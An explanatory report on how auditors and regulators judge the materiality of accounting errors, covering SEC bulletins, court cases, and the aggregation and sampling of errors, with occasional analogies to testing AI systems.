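Companies often argued that an error was a large percentage of earnings only because earnings were abnormally low in that period. They made this claim about 69 quarters or years. Acito and colleagues compared the earnings in each case with the company's average over the previous three years, and 15 were at or above the average. Three of the 15 were close to break-even, which the SEC accepts as an excuse, so 12 of the 69 claims (17%) were suspect. Comparing earnings with the periods just before and after raised the share to 26%.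 The SEC's staff did not challenge any of the claims.

A few companies also applied the 5% cut-off to much larger bases. For the median company in the sample, 5% of earnings was $3 million and 5% of assets was $84 million. Many accounting errors change earnings and assets by similar amounts, so the two cut-offs probably can't both be right.

Paik and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern in a different kind of disclosure. Companies regularly revise their estimates, for example when they decide their trucks will last eight years instead of six. US accounting rules require them to disclose a revision if its effect is material. Of the 4,335 revisions companies disclosed between 2006 and 2016, 58.7% changed pre-tax income by less than 5%, and the median change was 3.4%. The number of disclosures declined steadily from 4% to 6%, whereas it should jump at 5% if companies were following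 the 5% rule.

Paik and colleagues infer that companies use lower thresholds for revised estimates, or give more weight to circumstances other than size. Companies may instead be disclosing some revisions they consider immaterial, since the rules don't forbid it. The sample also leaves out revisions that companies didn't disclose, so it can't show exactly what threshold they use.

Embarrassment may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A company that admits a material error has to restate its accounts and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. Revising an estimate is much less embarrassing because people expect estimates to change. Companies therefore have a reason to call an error of 20% immaterial and little reason to hide a revision of 3%.

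### A fixed number or judgement

The best argument for a fixed number is consistency. The FRC compared the guidance of eight audit firms using an imaginary company with a pre-tax profit of £100 million and net assets of £500 million. For thresholds based on profit, £5 million was the highest that three firms allowed and the lowest in the range at four others. Thresholds based on net assets could be anything from £1 million to £25 million. Investors in this company could get a very different audit depending on which firm it hired, even if every auditor followed their firm's manual.

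A fixed number would also be easier to enforce, because a regulator would only have to show that an error exceeded it. Under the current standard, a regulator challenging a company's judgement has to argue about what a reasonable investor would think.

The main danger of a fixed threshold is that dishonest managers know how much they can get away with. If $200,000 were a safe limit for the invented company, its managers could overstate income by $199,000 whenever they needed to. The SEC's staff think investors would generally consider such a practice significant, even though each misstatement is just below the threshold.

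A single percentage also can't suit every reader of a company's accounts. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026), a summary of discussions among practitioners, gives the example of a small subsidiary whose accounts matter only to its parent company. The parent may not care about an error that would worry outside investors. But if a company is close to breaking the terms of a loan, even a small error could matter to the lender.

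Requiring every auditor to use the same percentage wouldn't make their thresholds consistent. As the invented company shows, rule-makers would also have to fix the base, define which costs an auditor may add back and decide how to treat losses. Every new rule would probably need exceptions, and companies would argue about the exceptions instead.

Auditors can come to treat even unofficial numbers as fixed rules. Participants in the FRC's discussions commonly thought that the percentages in the 2017 review had become a standard that auditors were afraid to depart from, partly because they feared criticism from inspectors. Those percentages came from audits of larger organizations, and for a small company they can lead to more testing than the readers of its accounts need. The participants still generally found ranges helpful, because ranges save time and make it harder to set a threshold much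 too high.

A default percentage that auditors can depart from if they explain why seems better than either extreme. It would keep much of the consistency without making $199,000 automatically safe. But someone has to check the explanations, and the SEC correspondence suggests that this often doesn't happen. Narrow rules could help. For example, barring companies from calling their earnings abnormally low unless they were below their three-year average would rule out most of the suspect claims without fixing the threshold itself.

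The international standard may soon change. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024 2027* (2026) schedules the start of a revision for 2027.

### Whether auditors should publish their thresholds

UK auditors have to state in their public reports what materiality threshold they used and how they applied it. According to Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020), the Netherlands also requires auditors to disclose the threshold, but the IAASB and the PCAOB decided not to require it.

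Publishing materiality thresholds lets people compare audits. Of the 25 audit committee chairs who told the FRC they were happy with their auditor's threshold, four had first looked at the thresholds in competitors' audit reports. Another committee challenged its auditor, which lowered the threshold and charged a higher fee.

Outside scrutiny may also make auditors more careful. In 2013 the FRC found that five of the six firms it reviewed had recently changed their guidance in ways that could raise thresholds or reduce testing. By 2017 four of the six had introduced lower thresholds for audits that used profit as the base. The firm that had looked most aggressive in 2013 had become the most cautious, using less than 5% of profit in about half of those audits. Either the regulator's criticism or publication could explain the change, since both came at about the same time.

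Investors may misread a published materiality figure as a guarantee that no larger error remains, although an audit gives only reasonable assurance. Managers might also use the figure to keep a deliberate misstatement just below it. Both worries are reasonable, but the second is weaker in the UK, where auditors already have to give the figure to the company's audit committee, so some people inside the company would know it even if investors did not.

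Published thresholds are also hard to compare if every auditor calculates them differently. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan (2022), in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, found that UK auditors use a wide variety of bases. Some auditors also give the threshold as a percentage of ordinary pre-tax profit, even when they used an adjusted figure to set it. This would be a sensible rule for all auditors. A threshold of $300,000 for the invented company sounds strict when stated as 0.5% of revenue, but investors might ask more questions if they saw it stated as 7.5% of income.

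## Qualitative factors that make a small error material

An error can be far below an auditor's threshold and still matter to investors. A misstatement of 1% of income is usually trivial, but it matters if it hides a bribe or makes a falling profit look like a rising one. Accountants call circumstances like these qualitative factors. The best-known list of them is in Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, guidance the SEC's staff wrote in 1999 after Arthur Levitt complained that companies were abusing the 5% rule.

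### The last penny of a forecast

The abuse often involved forecasts. Analysts predict how much a company will earn per share, and missing that forecast by a penny could cost the company millions of dollars in market value. In a speech that the law firm Latham & Watkins (2008) quoted to an SEC advisory committee, Levitt asked why companies worked so hard to create errors that they then called too small to matter. He suggested that companies used the errors to gain the last penny they needed to meet the forecast.

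The 4% overstatement in the bulletin's opening case came to two cents a share, so the company reported $0.52 a share when it had earned about $0.50. If analysts had forecast $0.52, the error would have hidden the company's failure to meet their forecast.

As staff guidance, the bulletin doesn't bind judges. But the SEC soon cited it in a brief asking an appeals court to revive a shareholder lawsuit, and the court found the bulletin persuasive.

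### The nine factors

The SEC's staff listed nine circumstances that may make a small misstatement material. One is how precisely the company could have measured the item. A company can calculate almost exactly what it owes its suppliers, but it can only estimate what it will pay if it loses a lawsuit. A $100,000 error is therefore more serious in the supplier bills than in the lawsuit estimate. The staff also accept that a larger deviation may be immaterial when the item is hard to measure.

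Two factors concern what investors expect. A misstatement may hide a change in earnings or another trend, or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. Investors buy shares for what the company will earn in future, so they may care more about whether profits are growing than about the exact amount.

A misstatement may also change a loss into a profit, or the reverse. John Huber, who wrote the Latham & Watkins letter, had learned as a young SEC lawyer in the 1970s that the dollar that took a company from profit to loss was material. An error of this kind is always larger than the reported profit or loss. If a company reports a profit of $50,000 and should have reported a loss, the error must be more than $50,000. It can be small only relative to something else, such as revenue or average profit over several years, so this factor matters most when an auditor has switched to one of those bases because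 profit is near zero.

A small error can also be material because of the part of the business it affects. Suppose a retailer gets 3% of its revenue from its website, but its managers keep telling investors that the website is the company's future. If the retailer overstates online sales by 20%, total revenue is wrong by only 0.6%, but investors have a badly mistaken idea of how the website is doing.

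Two more factors are compliance with regulations and compliance with contracts, including loan covenants, which are a borrower's promises to a lender about its finances. A bank may face restrictions if its capital falls even slightly below the required minimum.

The last two factors concern managers' conduct. A misstatement may increase their pay, for example by earning them a bonus, or it may conceal an unlawful transaction. If a company pays a $50,000 bribe and records it as a consulting fee, its total expenses and income are correct and only the label is wrong. But if the bribe were revealed, it could lead to prosecution and lost contracts, and investors would learn that they can't trust the people running the company.

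The staff did not present the list as complete. They also said that managers or auditors who expect investors to react strongly to news of a misstatement should take that into account, though they consider market reaction too blunt to determine materiality by itself. The staff did not say how many factors it takes to make an error material, or how to weigh those factors against the error's size.

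### One error, four broken limits

Several of these factors involve a limit that a small error can push a company across. Suppose a company reports pre-tax income of $4.05 million but has overstated its inventory by $100,000, so its correct income is $3.95 million. The error is about 2.5% of income, half the usual threshold.

The error also overstates the company's current assets, which are its cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. The company reports $15.05 million in current assets when it has $14.95 million, and it has $10 million of debts due within a year.

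| What depends on the figure | Reported | Correct | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with last year's income of $3.98 million | $4.05 million | $3.95 million | A fall looks like a rise |
| Analysts' forecast of $4.03 million | $4.05 million | $3.95 million | A miss looks like a success |
| Managers' bonus if income reaches $4 million | $4.05 million | $3.95 million | Managers get a bonus they did not earn |
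| Loan covenant: current assets at least 1.5 times short-term debts | 1.505 | 1.495 | A broken covenant looks kept |

The covenant could be the most expensive of these. If a breach lets the bank demand immediate repayment of an $8 million loan, a $100,000 error hides a possible demand for 80 times as much. A footnote to the bulletin describes the same problem with an inventory error that is immaterial to income but puts the company in default on its loans.

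How much the error matters depends on how close the company was to the limit. If its current assets had been twice its short-term debts, the same error would have made no difference to the bank. An auditor has to read the loan agreement to judge this, because examining the error more closely won't reveal the limit.

### Deliberate errors

The SEC's staff treat intent as evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers who deliberately change a figure presumably believe that the change will matter to investors. The court in the Texas Gulf Sulphur case reasoned similarly when it treated the insiders' own share purchases as evidence that the first drill hole was important. Intent is not one of the nine factors, though, and the staff don't think it makes a misstatement material by itself.

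A company that keeps each misstatement just below 5% can mislead investors badly over several years. In this invented example, managers hide some income in a good year and report it in a bad one:

| Year | Correct income | Reported income | Misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $95.5 million | −4.5% |
| 2 | $97 million | $97 million | None |
| 3 | $94 million | $98.2 million | +4.5% |

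Investors saw reported income rise by almost 3%, but actual income fell by 6%. If a 5% threshold made this acceptable, investors would have to assume that managers had adjusted every earnings figure to suit themselves.

A deliberate misstatement can also be illegal even if it is immaterial. The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the detail that would satisfy careful managers running their own affairs, not what investors would find important. SEC staff consider how significant the misstatement is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Companies don't have to spend large sums correcting small errors. An insignificant mistake by an ordinary billing system usually breaks no law, but a small false entry that senior managers make to smooth earnings may well do so, and knowingly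 falsifying the books can be a crime.

Auditors also have duties that don't depend on materiality. If they discover an illegal act that isn't clearly inconsequential, they must tell the company's management and make sure the audit committee knows about it. They may also have to do more testing or consider resigning. US law therefore has separate tests for whether an error misled investors and whether a company kept honest records, so a company can fail the records test even if its error didn't mislead investors.

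### Citizens Utilities

Appeals judges have applied the bulletin in three well-known cases, all in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In each, a trial judge had dismissed the investors' lawsuit before trial, largely because the amounts were small. At that stage, judges assume the investors' factual allegations are true, and they may dismiss a case for immateriality only if the error is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people could not disagree.

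The Second Circuit's *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000) concerned a communications and utilities company that had reported more than fifty years of rising earnings. In 1995 it earned $10.1 million in fees for helping to finance a telephone company operating in Hungary. According to the investors who sued, Citizens could meet expectations for 1995 without the fees, so it waited to record them until the first half of 1996 to keep the trend going.

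The trial judge compared the roughly $22 million in fees that Citizens recorded in 1996 with its revenue for the year and got 1.7%. The judge cited a newspaper report that most auditors used a threshold of 3% to 10%. The appeals judges thought the fees should be compared with quarterly as well as annual results, and with income, because the fees allegedly had no matching costs. The $6.9 million recorded in the first quarter was 17.7% of that quarter's after-tax income and 11.7% of its pre-tax income. It also allegedly accounted for most or all of the 15% rise in profit that Citizens had announced, and the fees had enabled the company to meet analysts' forecasts for the half-year.

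The judges revived the lawsuit and found the bulletin well reasoned and consistent with *Basic*. In 2002, the law firm Akin Gump called this the leading case on the bulletin. But the error was large when the judges compared it with quarterly income, so the case is a poor example of a small error becoming material.

### JP Morgan Chase

In 2009 the Second Circuit ruled for the bank in *ECA and Local 134 IBEW Joint Pension Trust v. JP Morgan Chase*. Shareholders alleged that JP Morgan Chase had helped Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, to disguise loans as gas trades. The bank had also recorded the deals as trades in its own accounts. Reclassifying the $2 billion as loans would have changed the label on about 0.3% of the bank's $715 billion in assets, without changing the total.

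The shareholders relied on three qualitative factors, and the judges rejected all of them:

- **Concealment of an unlawful transaction.** The shareholders had not alleged that the transaction itself was illegal, only that the bank should have described it differently.
- **An important part of the business.** The shareholders called Enron a key client, but it provided only about 0.1% of the bank's revenue.
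- **Market reaction.** The bank's shares fell by nearly 19% after its role became public, but the shareholders had not shown that the bank expected such a reaction to the misclassification.

The judges read the bulletin narrowly on the market reaction. The bulletin also allows a company's past price movements as a guide to what investors consider important. However, the price may have fallen more because of anger about the bank's dealings with Enron than because of concern about which line of the accounts the loans were on.

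### Blackstone

Investors won again in the Second Circuit's *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), usually called *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, which invests other people's money for a share of the profits, went public in June 2007. The investors complained that it had not explained how trouble at two of its investments might reduce its revenue. One was FGIC, a bond insurer exposed to risky mortgages. The other was Freescale, a chipmaker that had just lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer.

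Both investments were below 5% of the $88.4 billion that Blackstone managed. The trial judge found that only one qualitative factor applied, the effect on managers' pay, and thought it insufficient. The appeals judges found that two more applied, because corporate private equity, the part of Blackstone that held both investments, was its flagship business, and because the omissions hid a likely fall in earnings. They also refused to let Blackstone excuse a loss on one investment with possible gains on others.

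In all three cases, the percentages depended heavily on the base:

| Case | Share of a company-wide total | Share of a narrower base | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens Utilities | 1.7% of annual revenue | 17.7% of first-quarter after-tax income | Continued |
| JP Morgan Chase | 0.3% of assets | 2.6% of the category the bank had put the deals in | Dismissed |
| Blackstone: Freescale | 3.5% of assets under management | 9.4% of the private equity business | Continued |
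| Blackstone: FGIC | 0.4% of assets under management | 1.0% of the private equity business | Continued |

FGIC is the hardest of these to justify, because it was small even within the flagship business. If the other two factors were enough, few omissions from a share offering would be too small to matter, because almost any undisclosed bad news hides a possible fall in earnings, and almost any omission that raises the offering price benefits insiders who are selling. But the judges considered FGIC and Freescale together, and they had to decide only whether the investors' claim was plausible.

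Blackstone asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the judges had looked at one segment and ignored the business as a whole. The Court declined in October 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin* (2011). In August 2013, just before the trial, Blackstone agreed to pay $85 million, according to Law360's *Landmen Partners, Inc. et al v. The Blackstone Group, L.P. et al*, so no jury decided whether the omissions were material.

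Companies could still get suits dismissed early after the ruling. In 2015, the Second Circuit applied the bulletin's factors and upheld the dismissal of a case against the Royal Bank of Scotland (Paul, Weiss, *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds*, 2015).

### Whether auditors neglect the factors

Regulators have worried that auditors still look at the percentage and ignore everything else. For example, according to Akin Gump, the SEC alleged that the auditor of Sunbeam, an appliance maker, had found some of the disputed entries and proposed reversing them, but gave in when managers refused. The auditor argued that the entries fell within the 5% to 10% range that auditors used at the time, before the bulletin.

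When an auditor proposes a correction, managers can record it or leave the error in the accounts, which auditors call waiving the adjustment. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2022), in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, studied these decisions in a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. If auditors and managers considered qualitative factors, they should have been especially reluctant to waive a correction when the company was trying to reach an earnings target.

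Adjustments appear to be waived too readily. Choudhary and colleagues found that waived adjustments were linked to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets, one of the situations the bulletin warns about. They were also linked to material misstatements, so some of the errors that companies waived, or the habits behind them, were probably harmful.

Waived corrections are correlated with material errors, but companies with poor accounting may have more of both. Auditors seem to notice the risk. After a company waived corrections, its auditor tended to do more work, charge more and propose larger corrections in the next period.

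In a more exploratory analysis, the researchers found that, for a given amount of proposed corrections, auditors were less likely to resign from companies that waived more of them. This may be because auditors who want to keep a client are more willing to let its errors stand, or because auditors resign when the errors are too serious to waive.

### Reaching too far and second-guessing

Critics of the bulletin think it makes too many errors material. Huber agreed that a small error can be material, but wanted the SEC to limit the bulletin to that question instead of letting it govern materiality in general. About 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 US public companies restated their accounts in 2007. Huber argued that when so many companies restate, investors struggle to tell the serious errors from the rest, and that correcting trivial ones takes companies time and money. Some companies had restated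 because it was the cautious choice and nobody would question it.

The number of restatements doesn't show how much the bulletin contributed. Huber also blamed increasingly complex accounting rules, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had put more pressure on companies and auditors since 2002. But auditors do have an incentive to insist on corrections, because they rarely have to defend doing so, whereas if they call a 2% error immaterial, they may have to defend that judgement years later to someone who knows how the company turned out.

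Akin Gump objected mainly that auditors have to guess what managers intended. Direct evidence of intent is rare, and the same entry can fit either an honest mistake or fraud. The firm also expected more lawsuits to go to trial, because a judge can apply a percentage quickly but has to leave a dispute about circumstances to a jury. Harvey Pitt, who later chaired the SEC, had complained while in private practice that the bulletin departed from the accounting literature by implying that qualitative factors were at least as important as size.

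Auditors can check most of the nine factors without knowing what anyone intended, by comparing the error with the analysts' forecasts, the bonus plan and the loan agreement. This weakens the complaint about intent. The complaint about second-guessing is harder to answer, because without a rule for combining the factors, two careful auditors could consider the same list and disagree. Requiring auditors to record which factors they considered at the time would probably help, since a later critic would at least have to respond to their reasons.

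### Using the factors to excuse large errors

*Assessing Materiality*, a statement from the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant (Munter, 2022), describes companies making the opposite argument, that qualitative factors made a large error immaterial. Munter thinks this becomes harder to justify as the error grows, and warns against simply applying the bulletin's list in reverse.

A small error in a company's accounts can be material if it breaks a covenant, earns someone a bonus or hides a crime. The absence of these factors doesn't make a large error immaterial. If a company overstates its income by 20%, investors already have a reason to care. A company that had barely broken even might have a better case for calling the error immaterial, because 20% of its income would be a small amount.

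Munter rejects several other excuses. Some companies argued that investors ignore the part of the accounts that contains the error, but that reasoning could excuse almost any error there, however large. Others argued that many companies had made the same mistake, so nobody had meant to mislead. Intent can be evidence that an error is material, but its absence doesn't show that the error is immaterial, because an honest mistake can harm investors who rely on the figure as much as a deliberate one.

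Managers have strong reasons to make these arguments. A company must reissue its published accounts if they contain a material error, which is called a "Big R" restatement. The company may then face lawsuits and a lower share price, and its executives may have to return some of their pay. If the error is immaterial to the old accounts but would distort the current ones, the company can correct the old figures in its next report. This is called a "little r" restatement.

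Little r restatements rose from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020, while the total number fell every year from 2013 to 2020. Some people credit better financial controls and audits, but Munter's office had seen analyses that seemed biased towards the little r result. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because the share would rise if companies made fewer serious errors or if they called more of their serious errors immaterial.

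## Adding errors up, setting tolerances and sampling

Auditors usually find several errors, sometimes in opposite directions, and their tests have probably missed others. So they need rules for combining the errors they know about and a way to estimate the ones they haven't found. People who test AI systems need both too, but some of the auditors' methods work badly when a single system makes the same mistake thousands of times.

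### Judging errors alone and together

The SEC's staff tell companies and auditors to consider each misstatement by itself first, and then all of them together, because small errors can add up. Suppose the invented company has pre-tax income of $4 million, and its auditor sets overall materiality at 5% of that, or $200,000. Three errors that each overstate income by $80,000 are all below that amount, but together they overstate income by $240,000.

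Judging each error alone matters because errors can also cancel out. Suppose the company overstates both its revenue and its purchases by $6 million. It still reports income of $4 million, but investors think it sells 10% more than it does. In a similar example, the SEC's staff say that if revenue matters to investors and a company materially overstates it, the accounts are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves earnings unchanged. Investors look at revenue for its own sake, for instance to see whether customers are buying more.

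Auditors can still offset errors when they work out the effect on a total such as income. The staff ask them to be especially careful when one error is in an estimate and the other is in something the company can measure exactly. Suppose a company has overstated its sales by exactly $150,000, and its auditor thinks it has also overestimated future warranty claims by about $150,000. The estimated net effect on income is zero. But if the real warranty error is only $50,000, income is overstated by $100,000. If it is $250,000, income is understated by $100,000.

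Managers can also take advantage of offsetting. Suppose an auditor finds one error that overstates income by $120,000 and another that understates it by $120,000. The errors cancel out, so total income is right. If the managers correct only the second error, the company overstates its income by $120,000. The PCAOB treats this selective correction as a form of bias. It also tells auditors to investigate when managers respond to a list of errors by reporting new ones that offset it.

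Averages can hide AI errors in the same way. If a model recommends 50% too much of a drug for half of its patients and 50% too little for the other half, every patient's dose is wrong even though the average dose is right.

### Errors that build up over years

An error can also be small every year and large in total. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes a company that records $20 too much expense each year for five years, as though it owed someone the money. By the end of the fifth year, its balance sheet shows a debt that is $100 too high. Companies had been measuring errors like this in two ways:

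- The **rollover** method counts only the error that arose in this year's income statement, which is $20.
- The **iron curtain** method counts whatever it would take to correct the balance sheet at the end of the year, which is $100.

A company that uses only the rollover method can let the error grow indefinitely, because each year's addition is small. Eventually the error becomes so large that correcting it in a single year would badly distort that year's income. Some companies had told the SEC's staff that the incorrect balance should therefore stay in the accounts forever.

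The iron curtain method misses a different problem. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is correct and the method finds no error. But $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years, so the fifth year's expenses are $80 too low.

The staff therefore want companies to use both methods and adjust their accounts if either shows a material error. If correcting everything at once would materially distort the current year, the company should instead correct the earlier years' figures, which is called a "little r" restatement.

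The rollover method can also give the larger figure. In the bulletin's other example, a company recorded $110 of this year's revenue last year and $50 of next year's revenue this year. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low, which is the rollover figure. The amount that customers owe at the end of the year is $50 too high, which is the iron curtain figure.

AI errors can build up like this when a system works from its own earlier output. Suppose an AI assistant updates a patient's record after every visit and makes one small mistake each time. An evaluator who graded each update separately would find only minor errors. The evaluator would have to compare the whole record with the patient's actual history to see how inaccurate it had become.

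### Tolerable misstatement and the clearly trivial amount

Because small errors can go undetected and add up, auditors plan their tests using an amount called the tolerable misstatement, which is lower than overall materiality. The PCAOB requires it to be low enough that the uncorrected and undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material misstatement. Auditors must also consider the errors they found in earlier years, so they should usually set a lower amount for a company with a history of mistakes.

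The auditor also chooses a clearly trivial amount, below which errors don't need to go on the list at all. The invented company's three amounts might be:

| Amount | Value | Share of overall materiality | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $200,000 | 100% | Judging the accounts as a whole |
| Tolerable misstatement | $150,000 | 75% | Planning the tests of each account |
| Clearly trivial amount | $10,000 | 5% | Deciding which errors to record |

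The PCAOB's standards don't prescribe these percentages. A tolerable misstatement of $150,000 leaves a margin of $50,000 but doesn't guarantee that the total will stay below $200,000, because several accounts could each contain an error of $100,000. The auditor still has to add up the results at the end.

"Clearly trivial" is a much stricter standard than "immaterial". The PCAOB requires clearly trivial errors to be inconsequential by any measure of size, nature or circumstances, both individually and together. If there is any doubt, the error isn't trivial. An auditor could ignore a $400 mistake in a telephone bill but not a $400 bribe, because the nature of a bribe makes it consequential.

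The auditor also has to consider how many small errors there could be. If the company made 21 errors of $9,900 in the same direction, they would add up to $207,900, which is more than overall materiality, and none of them would appear on the auditor's list. A $10,000 cutoff is therefore safe only if the auditor has good reason to think there aren't that many small errors.

### Choosing dollars instead of invoices

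The company may have tens of thousands of purchase invoices, far too many to check. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars at random and checks the invoice that each dollar belongs to. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one. This focuses the checking on invoices that could contain large overstatements, since an invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount.

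*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey from the late 1980s, traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, who began studying statistical sampling for his accounting firm in the late 1950s. Ordinary statistical formulas work badly when errors are rare. In one group of audits, the median error rate for the amounts customers owed was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 would typically contain about two errors. If the sample contained none, the usual formula would give a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor had checked everything.

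The survey also shows how unreliable the usual formula can be when a sample contains errors. In a simulation in which 1% of items had overstatements, researchers drew samples of 100 and calculated 95% confidence intervals. The true total error should have exceeded the interval's upper limit 2.5% of the time, but it did so 48.5% of the time. An AI evaluator who uses the same kind of formula to estimate the cost of rare failures could be just as badly misled.

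For the invented company's purchases, the auditor wants 95% confidence, which requires a factor of 3.0. The sample size is

3.0 × $50,000,000 ÷ $150,000 = 1,000

The sampling interval is $50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $50,000. The auditor picks a random starting point between 1 and 50,000, say 20,000, and then selects every 50,000th dollar after it. With a running total of the invoices, it is easy to see which ones to check:

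| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12,000 | 1 to 12,000 | None |
| B | $30,000 | 12,001 to 42,000 | 20,000 |
| C | $5,000 | 42,001 to 47,000 | None |
| D | $60,000 | 47,001 to 107,000 | 70,000 |
| E | $9,000 | 107,001 to 116,000 | None |
| F | $14,000 | 116,001 to 130,000 | 120,000 |

Invoice D was certain to be selected because it is larger than the interval. Invoice C had only a 10% chance.

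The factor of 3.0 comes from the chance of missing everything. Suppose $150,000 of the recorded purchases never happened. That is 0.3% of the dollars in the account, so the chance that 1,000 random dollars all miss the false purchases is

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the company had overstated its purchases by the full tolerable amount in this way, the auditor would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one false purchase.

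Auditors often need a smaller sample because they have other evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* includes a formula that some of them use to combine it:

risk that the sample misses the error = overall risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk × risk that other tests miss the error)

Inherent risk is how prone the account is to error before any checks, and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail. Suppose the auditor accepts an overall risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and thinks the company's checks would miss a large error 50% of the time and the other tests would miss it 30% of the time. The sample can then have a risk of missing the error of 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. The factor falls from 3.0 to about 1.1, and the sample size falls from 1,000 to about 370.

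This formula works only if the checks fail independently. An AI developer who uses one copy of a model to check another copy's answers can't safely multiply the two risks, because both copies might make the same mistake.

### How large the total error could be

Even if the auditor checks all 1,000 selections and finds no errors, the rest of the account could still contain some. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, the guide to one audit program, tells auditors to calculate an allowance for this even when they have found no errors. Here the upper limit is 3.0 × $50,000 = $150,000, which doesn't exceed the tolerable misstatement, so the auditor can accept the account.

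Suppose the auditor finds that the company recorded a $6,000 purchase as $8,000. The error is 25% of the recorded amount. The invoice represents an interval of $50,000, so the projected misstatement is 25% of $50,000, or $12,500, even though the auditor has found a misstatement of only $2,000.

The upper limit rises by more than $12,500. The factor of 3.0 is the expected number of errors at which a sample would contain none just 5% of the time. For a sample to contain at most one error just 5% of the time, the expected number has to be about 4.75. The auditor applies the difference between the two factors to the error:

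upper limit = 3.0 × $50,000 + (4.75 − 3.0) × 25% × $50,000 = $171,875

The limit of about $171,900 is above the tolerable misstatement of $150,000, so the auditor can't accept the $50 million of purchases on this evidence. A single $2,000 mistake was enough to cause this because the sample was only just large enough to pass with no errors. The best estimate of the total misstatement is still $12,500, not $171,900.

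The auditor could extend the sample to 1,250 dollars. If no more errors turned up, the interval would be $40,000, the projected misstatement $10,000 and the upper limit $137,500, which is low enough. The confidence would be a little lower than 95%, though, because the account would have had two chances to pass. AI developers face the same temptation to extend testing when a system narrowly fails.

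This way of calculating the limit is called the Stringer bound. When the survey appeared, nobody had proved that the bound always gives the stated level of confidence, but simulations suggested that it did and that it often overstated the possible error. An auditor may therefore do extra work on an account that was fine. The PCAOB considers such a false alarm less serious than wrongly accepting an account, because further tests would ordinarily reveal the mistake.

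### When there are no prices to add up

Many tests simply count failures. If a system passes n independent tests, the highest failure rate p that is consistent with this at 95% confidence solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is very close to 3/n, which is the same factor of 3 as in the audit:

| Tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur in a million uses |
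|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Auditors use the same reasoning when they test whether a company's staff followed its procedures, such as getting a manager's approval before paying an invoice. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% checks 60 items. If none fail, the auditor may accept the result. If two or more fail, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be too high. One failure in 60 gives an upper limit of about 8% for the true rate, and two give about 10%.

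For an AI system, 3/n is often too optimistic because it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses and that the grader recognizes every failure. If an LLM grader notices only half of the failures, a clean result gives an upper limit of about 6/n on the failure rate. A larger sample doesn't make the grader better at recognizing failures. Similarly, the PCAOB points out that auditors could examine every item and still fail to recognize an error.

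### From the sample to the whole company

An auditor's conclusion covers all the items that could have been in the sample. In another of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor checks every twentieth item in an account of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000. The 50 items checked are one-twentieth of the account, so the projected misstatement is 20 × $3,000 = $60,000. The auditor also checks every item that is too important to sample, and adds any errors found there to the projected misstatement.

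The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal bodies, follows the same principle when it uses monetary-unit sampling. In an example from GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), an auditor with a sampling interval of $300,000 finds a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item and a $100 error in a $1,000 item. The $50,000 error counts as $50,000, because the auditor checks every item that large. The $100 error is 10% of its item and counts as 10% of the interval, or $30,000, because the item represents many similar ones that the auditor didn't check.

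The PCAOB doesn't let auditors assume that an error is isolated, even if managers want to dismiss it as a one-off. GAO lets auditors leave an error out of the projection only if they have highly persuasive evidence that it isn't typical, have tested for the same kind of error elsewhere, and have the audit director's approval.

The auditor then combines the results from all the accounts. The international standard on this, ISA 450, separates factual misstatements, about which there is no doubt, from judgemental ones, such as an unreasonable estimate, and from those projected from samples. Suppose the invented company's auditor ends up with this list:

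| Error | Type | Effect on income |
|---|---|---|
| The company recorded some sales a month early | Factual | +$90,000 |
| The company's warranty estimate is below the reasonable range | Judgemental | +$60,000 |
| Inventory is too high | Projected | +$55,000 |
| Purchases are too high | Projected | −$10,000 |
| **Total** | | **+$195,000** |

The total is below $200,000, but the auditor shouldn't approve the accounts yet. The $10,000 offset is projected from a single invoice, and without it the total would be $205,000. The tests probably also missed some errors. When the total gets close to overall materiality, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do more testing or make sure managers have corrected enough errors to reduce the risk. If the company corrects the early sales, the total falls to $105,000, which leaves much more room for missed errors. The auditor would still have to consider whether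 any remaining error breaks a loan covenant or earns someone a bonus.

### One system, the same error thousands of times

Suppose the company starts using an AI system to enter its invoices, and the system leaves out one supplier's discount. It records 8,000 invoices at $150 each when they should be $120. Each error is $30, far below the clearly trivial amount of $10,000, but together the errors total $240,000, which is above overall materiality.

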